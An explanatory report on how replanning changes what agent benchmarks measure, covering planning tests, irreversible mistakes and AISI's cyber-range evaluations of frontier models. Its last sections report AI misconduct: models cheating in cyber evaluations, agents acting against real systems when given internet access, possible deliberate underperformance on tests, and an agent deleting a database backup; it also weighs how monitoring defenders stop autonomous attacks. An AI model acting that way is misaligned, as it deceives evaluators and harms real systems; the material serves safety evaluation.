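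The best models triggered the most new constraints per turn. The benchmark reveals a constraint only after a proposal violates it, so a model that varies its proposals uncovers more constraints than one that makes small changes to the same idea. This works because a rejected proposal uses only one turn, but a person might lose patience after answering six bad suggestions.

### Tools that stop working

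Much of the same team also studied tools that fail while the agent is using them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 tasks set in an imaginary shop, with 1,665 software tools for looking up orders, products, stores and so on. Despite its name, the benchmark does not use PlanBench's problems. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls, most of which supply information that a later call needs.

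The model cannot see the full list of tools. It has to search for them by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. It has 100 turns to reach an answer. Without any sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.06% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08% and GPT-5.4 51.90%. Weaker models mostly searched forward from the information they had. More successful ones also worked backward from the answer, searching for tools that could produce it.

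In the harder versions, the software replaces some of the tools that lead to the answer but always leaves at least one route open. Suppose the agent needs a tool that returns the refund status of an order. It may get one of three substitutes:

- a tool that reports an error, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- a tool that returns nonsense as if nothing were wrong, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool that works but does something else, such as returning the order status

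With only one route left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30%. When the remaining route was the longest one, it fell to 11.36%. A longer route is harder to find and follow in any case, so part of that drop is unrelated to noticing failures.

Of the three substitutes, nonsense returned without an error message hurt every model examined the most. The models also tried to use this output in later calls more often. Without an error message to prompt replanning, an agent that receives "tuna" has reason to replan only if it checks whether the answer makes sense.

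Extra attempts improved most models' results by less than five percentage points. Whenever a model was about to submit a wrong answer, the software could prompt it to keep exploring, up to five times. Extra attempts had helped GPT-4 much more in Blocksworld, where each answer was a complete new plan. In these tasks, the model continued from the same record, which still contained the misleading results.

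In the version without sabotage, replanning broke down in the same way in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs. The model made some progress, called a tool that did not help, and never made progress again. Across the models analysed, 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the model had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. The models tended to choose from their latest search results, although the useful tool had often appeared several searches earlier.

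Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from an unhelpful call, based on the finding that only 3.0% of failed runs show progress after one. This figure cannot give the overall rate of recovery, because it leaves out runs in which the agent recovered and finished the task. Calculating that rate would also require the same count for successful runs.

### What a one-pass version would measure

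AdaPlanBench and PlanBench-XL test replanning more directly than most benchmarks, but their main results don't measure how much a one-pass test underestimates an agent, because neither benchmark includes a one-pass version of its tasks. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include one either. GPT-5's 67.75% is a value for q, the agent's success rate, but there is no matching value for p, the one-pass success rate.

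The choice of p is also less obvious than in Blocksworld, since the planner could receive either the information the agent starts with or everything the agent could find out. In the drawer example, a robot that must plan without looking succeeds 10% of the time. If somebody tells it the key is in drawer 7, it succeeds every time with a two-action plan. The agent also succeeds every time, but needs 6.5 actions on average.

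Comparing the agent with the uninformed planner mainly measures the value of the missing information, which even a perfect planner would need. GPT-4's improvement on database questions comes largely from getting this information. Comparing the agent with the informed planner measures what the agent gains by correcting its own errors, minus what it loses through searching, forgetting and mistaken actions. This difference can be negative, because a model that receives all 40 constraints at once might write a better plan than one that discovers them over six turns and damages its plan with each repair.

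AdaPlanBench could provide both comparisons with little extra work. The first proposal in every run is already an uninformed one-pass plan, and the checker already uses the complete list of constraints. PlanBench-XL's software likewise has information on which tools work and which routes lead to the answer. A planner given that information could write the sequence of calls in advance, with placeholders for the values each call returns. For ARC-AGI-3, somebody would have to write down the rules and goal of each game, and the model would then have to submit all its moves before seeing the result of any.

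## When mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that acts first and revises later needs a world where errors show up soon, are easy to repair, and leave the goal reachable. Ordinary Blocksworld meets all three conditions, since the agent sees every block after each action and can quickly undo any move.

A larger budget can make up for a mistake that is noticed late or takes a lot to repair, but it cannot help an agent in a dead end. A tight limit on actions, like the one in the kitchen test, can have the same effect as a dead end. *TAPE* (2026) adds budgets and limits on actions or tool calls to existing tests, including Sokoban and AlfWorld, to make it harder for agents to recover from a mistake.

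### Blocks that stick

Suppose the three blocks from the tower example now have glue on them, so a block stays for good wherever the hand stacks it. C starts on A but is still loose. The goal is again A on B and B on C, and the model follows the same faulty plan. It puts C on the table, picks up A (step 3), stacks A on B (step 4), then tries to pick up B (step 5).

Step 4 makes the goal unreachable, even though no rule forbids it and it achieves one of the two goal conditions. B still has to go on top of C, but the hand can lift only a clear block, and A can never come off B. At step 5 the agent receives the message "B is not clear", which was enough for a recovery in ordinary Blocksworld but arrives one action too late here. After step 3, the agent could still have put A down and picked up B instead.

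Suppose a model makes this mistake in 40% of its attempts and makes no others. Its one-pass score is 60% with or without glue. As an agent that repairs its errors where it can, it succeeds every time in ordinary Blocksworld and 60% of the time with glue. The one-pass test therefore underestimates the agent by 40 percentage points in ordinary Blocksworld but is accurate with glue.

To do better when the blocks are glued, the agent has to find the mistake before step 4. It could work out what the step does to B, submit the plan to a validator, or rehearse it with unglued blocks.

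Agents that work on computers can make similar irreversible mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which sorts agents' failures into types, gives the example of an agent that moves a database and deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. Deleting the backup after the transfer would have been harmless, but when the transfer fails, the agent has no backup to restore.

### FF-Replan

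Planning researchers argued about the value of replanning long before language models. The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, set problems in which actions have chance outcomes, such as a hand that sometimes drops a block. Most entries calculated with the probabilities of these outcomes. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it worked:

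1. For every action, the program keeps only the most likely outcome and treats it as certain.
2. A conventional planner called FF finds a plan for this simplified problem.
3. The program carries out the plan for as long as every action has the expected effect.
4. After an unexpected effect, FF makes a new plan from the current state.

Yoon and colleagues later built an "all-outcomes" version, which turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so FF can plan as if it could choose what happens. This is very optimistic, but it avoids one failure of the original version. In a travel problem where attempts to complete an action rarely work, the original treated every attempt as a failure, found no plan, and failed in all 30 runs. The all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30 by trying repeatedly.

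The competition had 20 problems with 30 runs each. In 14 of them, the planner had to stack blocks or deliver boxes. Bad luck there meant a dropped block or a truck in the wrong city, and a new plan could put it right. Yoon and colleagues name three problems with dead ends:

- Exploding blocks: a block may detonate when the hand puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath.
- Tyres: a car can take either of two routes, only one of which has spare tyres along the way.
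- A version of Tower of Hanoi: the player may move two disks at once, at a higher risk of ruining the puzzle.

The table gives the number of successful runs, added up from the published results:

| Problems | Runs | Original version | All-outcomes version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Tyres | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| The other 17 problems | 510 | 404 (79%) | 509 (99.8%) |

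The original version had the most successful runs of any planner that used neither human advice nor learning. It would have come fifth if only the three problems with dead ends had counted. Its failures on the tyre problem were avoidable, since another planner succeeded in all 30 runs of that problem.

In the exploding blocks problem, each block can explode only once, so the best strategy is to keep putting it down on a block the tower doesn't need until it explodes, and then build. A planner that ignores chance assumes no block will explode, so it has no reason to do this. Calculating with probabilities didn't guarantee success either, since no other planner completed a single run.

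### Problems that defeat a replanner

In the same year, Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems put a replanner at a disadvantage. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their work, gives three conditions:

1. More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
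2. The agent's choices, and not luck alone, affect which path it takes.
3. At some point on the way, one action carries a higher risk of a dead end than another, although the agent could still reach the goal after either.

Blocksworld with a clumsy hand fails the third condition because it has no dead ends. A problem with unavoidable dead ends also fails it, because careful planning doesn't help.

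A simple example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. The original FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome of climbing down, a safe descent, and therefore chooses to climb. The all-outcomes version does the same if it looks for the shortest plan. Both fail in 40% of runs, because replanning is impossible after a fatal fall.

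A third method gives each outcome a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability, and searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty. A safe climb has probability 0.6, so its penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Help is certain, so its penalty is 0, and the climber waits for the ladder.

This method can still go wrong, because it compares single chains of events. Suppose the climber cannot call for help but can take a dark staircase that is equally likely to come out at the front or the back of the building, both of which are safe. The planner gives each exit a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. That is more than the 0.51 for climbing, so the planner would climb even though the staircase never fails.

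Dead ends alone do not make a test hard for a replanner. Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the nine groups of problems from the 2006 competition, five of which contained dead ends. It succeeded more often than the official winner in eight groups, including four of those five. They attribute this partly to its speed on large problems, but also found the problems easier than they looked. The planner seldom had to account for explosions, and many of the tyre problems did not require choosing a route carefully. FF-Replan appeared to have been lucky on the tyre problems that did.

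Yoon and colleagues concede that FF-Replan did so well because most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning when outcomes depend on chance. They suggest that organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which it does badly, and later competitions did move toward probabilistically interesting problems. But a test built to defeat replanners will underrate them for work in which most errors can be repaired. A benchmark result predicts an agent's success only if avoidable dead ends are about as common in the benchmark as in the agent's work.

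A small addition also reduced FF-Replan's weakness. Before each real action, a prototype simulated every available action several times, let FF-Replan continue from each result, and compared the outcomes. This significantly improved the success rate on the 2006 exploding blocks. The program still replanned, but it could now find some dead ends in simulation before acting.

### Kambhampati on ergodic worlds

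Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, makes a similar objection to claims about language models. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. In a non-ergodic environment, the agent can get stuck. In the 2024 conference tutorial *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, Kambhampati writes that "Planning is most critical in non-ergodic environments!" In ergodic ones, he says, an agent can "blunder on".

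He concludes that testing in a simulator the agent can reset may hide the fact that the real world has no reset. He also concludes that having one correct plan among several is not enough if the agent may be unable to undo the first one it tries. With the glued blocks, three independent plans from the 60% model would include a correct one 94% of the time, but the first attempt would still ruin the blocks 40% of the time.

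Kambhampati and colleagues use the same point to explain some of the claims that language models can plan. In their view, ReAct and a related method largely avoided the difficult part of AlfWorld, which is that one part of a task can interfere with another. The methods either worked on one subgoal at a time or relied on being able to undo mistakes in the simulated household. They also warn against confusing acting with planning, because being able to call a service does not guarantee that an agent's calls will produce the desired result.

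Feedback is still useful in a world with dead ends. The climber on the roof, for example, still has to see whether the ladder is back. Ergodicity is a stricter condition than an agent needs, because the agent only has to reach its goal, not return to every earlier state. A cook who burns a slice of toast can't unburn it but can still serve breakfast if there is more bread.

The main reply to Kambhampati is that people can make many environments reversible. Version control keeps earlier copies of a program, a backup can restore a database, and an agent can try a risky command on a copy of the computer first. A test that allows resets is realistic when the deployed agent has the same safeguards. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes another example, BacktrackAgent, which operates programs through their screens. It checks whether an action has gone wrong and uses a record of its earlier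 steps to return to a useful state.

Backups and trial copies have limits. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* notes that external services, permissions and irreversible transactions can remove options. Restoring a backup does not recall an email or reverse a payment, and someone has to make the backup in time and stop the agent from deleting it. A trial copy helps only if it behaves like the original.

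Most tasks probably mix reversible and irreversible steps, so an agent could revise freely for most of the task and check carefully, or ask a person, before the steps it cannot undo. If three of a task's 50 steps are irreversible and the agent gets each of those wrong 5% of the time, it succeeds in 86% of attempts, provided it can repair every other mistake. But the agent has to recognise the irreversible steps in advance, which is difficult when one of them, such as stacking A on B, looks like any other move.

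### Completing household tasks safely

An agent can also reach its goal and leave a hazard behind. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tests this with simulated household tasks. In one, the agent has to make toast and put it on a plate, and to complete the task safely it must also switch the toaster off.

The benchmark has two sets of tasks. The first contains 100 tasks, 30 of which are harmful instructions that the agent should refuse, such as washing a computer mouse in the sink. The second adapts 50 tasks from an existing benchmark. The table gives GPT-4.1-Mini's results in percent. In the last two rows, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, criticised each attempt before the agent tried again.

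| Method | First set: completed | First set: completed safely | Second set: completed | Second set: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass plan | 10 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Step by step | 42 | 24 | 60 | 58 |
| Step by step with thoughts (ReAct) | 47 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| ReAct, one round of replanning | 54 | 38 | 78 | 74 |
| ReAct, three rounds of replanning | 56 | 39 | 84 | 78 |

Acting step by step more than quadrupled the number of completed tasks in the first set, but it also raised the number completed unsafely from 2 to 18. Only 13 of the 100 one-pass plans were executable, and 10 of those completed the task. Most one-pass failures therefore involved an impossible action, which an agent can correct after the action is rejected. Leaving a toaster on produces no error, so the agent has to think of turning it off without being prompted. Wang and colleagues' robot arm had the same problem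 with rules about the order of moves.

Compared with ReAct alone, three rounds of criticism and replanning raised both completed tasks and safely completed tasks by nine, so the number of unsafe completions stayed at 17. Criticism may also partly replace explicit safety rules. When Sadhu and colleagues removed the safety guidelines from the prompt, ReAct's rate of safe completion in the second set fell from 60% to 28%. With one round of criticism, it fell only from 74% to 70%.

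The harmful instructions account for almost none of the gap between completed and safely completed tasks. With one round of criticism, GPT-4.1-Mini completed 52 of the 70 ordinary tasks in the first set, 36 of them safely. Half of its completions on the most complex tasks were unsafe, compared with 3 of 17 on the simplest. The agents refused only one or two of the 30 harmful instructions.

Extra rounds take time and computation, as Sadhu and colleagues point out, and in a real household the agent may not get another try after something has broken. The benchmark also scores safety by the state of the home at the end, so a toaster that the agent leaves on for a while and then switches off counts as safe. The agent could still have removed many of the hazards that the benchmark measures, so it provides little direct evidence about dead ends. GPT-4.1-Mini is well behind current models. GPT-4.1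 did better but showed a similar gap, completing 58% of the first set with ReAct and 40% safely.

### Driving scores without consequences

In research on self-driving cars, tests without feedback often make planners look better than they are. "Open-loop" has a different meaning in this field. The planner receives a recorded moment from a human's drive and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds, rather than writing a full plan for the journey. Its score depends on how closely the prediction matches the path the human took. It then receives another recorded moment, regardless of what it predicted. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planner's path, and the next decision starts from wherever the car ends up.

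Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every second. Its error stays small when it is compared with a recording of a human driver, because each prediction starts from the human's position. In simulation the errors add up, and after 15 seconds the car is a metre and a half off course. The planner may then do even worse, because its training data probably included few examples of a car so far out of its lane. Scoring a planner against the recording can also penalise good driving, for example when the planner brakes for an obstacle that the human steered around.

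*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of test using nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator. A simple network that received little more than the centre line of the route and the car's own motion matched the human paths better than the other planners. In simulation, it drove much worse than an old hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Dauner and colleagues also extended that rule with a short forecast, so that the planner tries out several paths before choosing one. This planner did very well in simulation but matched the recorded human paths poorly.

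*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found a related weakness in nuScenes, another widely used dataset. A network given the car's motion but no camera images matched the recorded paths about as well as systems that used cameras. Assuming that the car will keep moving the same way is usually accurate for the next few seconds, and the test never puts the car where that assumption would have taken it.

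Testing a planner on a driving log has the opposite bias from a one-pass plan test, where an early mistake still counts at the end of the plan. The log test resets the car to the human driver's position before every prediction, which erases the planner's earlier mistakes without the planner having to correct them.

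## What a failed plan test says about the risk from an agent

Low scores on one-pass plan tests seem to support a reassuring argument about language-model agents:

1. The system fails one-pass plan tests.
2. Causing serious harm requires a long plan in which every step is correct.
3. Therefore, the system cannot cause serious harm.

### LeCun and the Bath study

Two well-known dismissals of catastrophic risk resemble this argument, though neither relies on plan tests. In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether people should fear the future of AI. According to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, he called the idea "complete B.S."

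Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* also quotes LeCun's earlier reply to a researcher who had urged work on controlling systems much smarter than people. LeCun wrote that this would first take "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* summarises his view that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, all of which a cat has.

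This claim is weaker than the numbered argument because planning is only one of four missing abilities, and LeCun was talking about the systems of 2024. He also doesn't think that a machine able to plan would have to be dangerous. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for "systems that can plan actions" and that are "controllable and safe by design". In a 2023 debate, he made an argument about accumulating errors that is closer to the second premise.

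The University of Bath made the other dismissal in a 2024 press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*. It said that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the underlying study, rejected the fear that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning".

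The study examined "emergent abilities", meaning success at tasks that a model has never come across before, and did not test plans. It attributed these abilities to the model's memory, its command of language and its ability to follow instructions and examples in the prompt. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, drew a more careful conclusion than the headline. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with specific threats. The release also says that people can misuse the technology for fraud and fake news. In February 2025 the university published a post with a similar headline, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*.

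Both LeCun and the Bath team therefore infer from missing abilities that there is no existential threat. The numbered argument goes further than anything either of them said, but it is tempting because a low score on a plan test looks like measured proof that one of those abilities is missing.

### What "fails" and "the system" mean

The first premise is out of date for the strongest models. The Bath release predicted that language models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but in September of the same year o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. The source of that ability doesn't matter when judging risk, though a defender of the prediction could say that it came from extra training and not from size alone.

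Even for a model with low scores, "fails" can mean anything from "never succeeds" to "usually doesn't succeed". A model that gets each step of a 32-step task right 90% of the time writes a completely correct plan in only 3.4% of attempts. But somebody who can run the model 100 times, and loses nothing when it fails, has a 97% chance of at least one success.

The word "system" also changes meaning between the first line and the last. The test examines a model that writes text, while the conclusion is about an agent that may have tools, a memory and a human operator. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, demonstrated the difference in June 2024 with an experiment called Project Naptime. It retested language models on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta on which they had done badly. Project Zero gave them tools for reading and running code and let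 them work in several steps. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 in one group of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 in another. Those models are now obsolete, and tools and feedback do not explain the whole gain, because Project Zero also allowed repeated attempts at each task. But the retest showed, within months of the original scores, that those scores were not a limit on what the same models could do.

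### Does serious harm require a correct plan?

An agent that can look around, try an action, and try another after a refusal may assemble a successful attack one action at a time, without anyone writing out the sequence beforehand. In hindsight, the attack will still look like the product of a long, correct plan, because once somebody deletes the detours, the record contains only the actions that led to the goal.

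An agent can cause some kinds of harm without a plan. For example, it can delete the only backup of a database with a single wrong action. Poor planning makes this kind of accident more likely, so a low score on a plan test is no reason to think an agent won't cause one.

The premise is more plausible where the first mistake is final, or where it alerts somebody who can stop the agent. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and one action in ten is a mistake. A mistake leaves everything as it was, so the agent can try the step again, but with probability a somebody notices and shuts the agent out for good. The agent then completes each step with probability

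0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1a)

and the whole attack with that probability to the power of 32. The last column of the table gives the chance of success against at least one of ten separate targets.

| Share of mistakes that get the agent shut out | One target | At least one of ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 42% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 86% |
| All | 3.4% | 29% |

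The bottom row represents a one-pass plan test, and the top row represents a world where the agent can continue indefinitely. Real targets lie somewhere between. A defender who catches half of the mistakes cuts the agent's chances by more than four fifths. That is a large benefit to that defender, but it is much less reassuring for the ten as a group if the attacker does not care which of them falls.

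The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that only mistakes attract attention. In a real network, a correct action can also set off an alarm, and an alarm may fail to go off. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own computer platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event.

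### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI has tested the second premise fairly directly. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and requires a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and chooses its actions as it goes.

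AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

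The range has no one-pass version. Even an excellent planner would probably score close to zero on one, because the agent discovers the machines and their weaknesses only during the attack. A long attack therefore does not require a long plan written in advance, at least on this network.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The ranges therefore belong in the top row of the table above. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

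Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* presented this uncertainty as a finding. It reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on a hardened network. The numbered argument contains the same mistake, because it treats an ability that a test did not demonstrate as one the system lacks.

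### From a forgiving range to a defended target

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent which succeeds in a forgiving test range would also succeed against an actively defended target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair reason not to read too much into benchmarks, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what the model could do, because it also depends on the model's safeguards, who used it, and whether they tried to cause harm.

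Harder tests have since answered part of the question. AISI's "Zero Energy" range simulates a company network with stronger security and no planted attack route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault.

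The two models worked in a way that would be impossible in a one-pass test. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI attaches many caveats to this result as well. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to incidents. One standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now have. A configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they could skip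 part of the attack that the range was meant to test.

Other limits of the test made it harder for the models. They had no internet access, and AISI notes that better software around them, a bigger budget or a human helper could all have improved their results. For such reasons AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings may be a floor for what the models can do on this network. But the test had no security team, and against an organisation whose staff watch for intruders, the models could easily lose more from that monitoring than they would gain from internet access.

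Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority that advises organisations on computer security, draws that distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he also thinks the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, which he calls "perhaps likely" given the level of security the NCSC often finds. Both judgements can be right, because many organisations have no capable security team.

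In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how a defender affects an attack by running attacks on the same networks with and without one. Both the attacker and the defender were agents based on language models. The defender could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target without a defender and none against the most effective form of defence. On a military-style network, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to zero. On a company network, the attack slowed to a third of its speed, and the attacker took over 45% fewer machines.

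These large effects support the claim that the second premise holds better against an opponent who reacts. But the defenders also removed weaknesses from the machines, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from catching the attacker's mistakes. Some defenders had full control of every machine from the start, and few human teams could use that control so quickly. The lead authors work for a security company, and the provider of two of the networks also took part in the study.

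On the company network, a smaller model in the defender's role detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model had. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. This suggests that, in the calculation above, a mistake by the attacker counts only if the defender responds to it effectively.

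### Evidence for a claim of inability

Evaluators can still show that an agent cannot do something. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, for use in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting). An inability argument needs tests that match the setting in at least the agent's tools, the feedback it receives, its budget and the consequences of an error.

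The tools and feedback in the test have to be at least as good as those available to the people who might use the agent. This includes help from a person, which AISI did not measure in "Zero Energy". Testing parts of the task separately is not an adequate substitute for testing the whole. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in order or to fix their own errors. A model could therefore pass every part and still fail the whole task. A system with several models, or with a human to correct it, could also fail some parts and still complete the whole task.

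The token limit alone can decide whether a model passes. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks, to keep the results comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens. If a real user would not face the limit, failing under it doesn't show that the agent can't do the task.

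The number of attempts is part of the budget, and it also determines how much a string of failures can prove. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts one time in twenty. Lowering this upper bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168 per run, so 300 runs would cost around $50,000. Even a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so the number of tests has to reflect how often somebody could try.

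The consequences of an error in the test must also match those in the real setting, or the test can make the risk look too high or too low. If the real target has people who will respond to an alarm, the test needs them too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in cyber evaluations for this reason. If the real user can reset and try again, as somebody practising on a copy of a program can, a test that ends at the first error is too strict. A one-pass plan test suits only a setting where the agent has a full description of the situation, cannot observe anything once it has begun and cannot repair any error. In that setting, a consistently low score on similar problems would be good evidence that the agent will usually fail.

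The test also depends on the model trying to succeed, because a model that deliberately does badly would appear harmless. In 2025, AISI reported on an experiment with ten methods for detecting this. Successes need checking too, because an agent that exploits a flaw in the test has not shown that it could do the real task. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

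Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These controls make the tests safer, but they also widen the gap between the agent's tools and a real attacker's, so failure in a restricted test is weaker evidence that the agent would fail with an attacker's tools.

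A finding that a system can't do something applies only to one version of it at one time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at "Zero Energy", and the next major model in the series succeeded in every completed run. Mythos Preview improved between checkpoints without a new release. According to Haigh, models that anyone can download trail the frontier by four to six months, so he expects them to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
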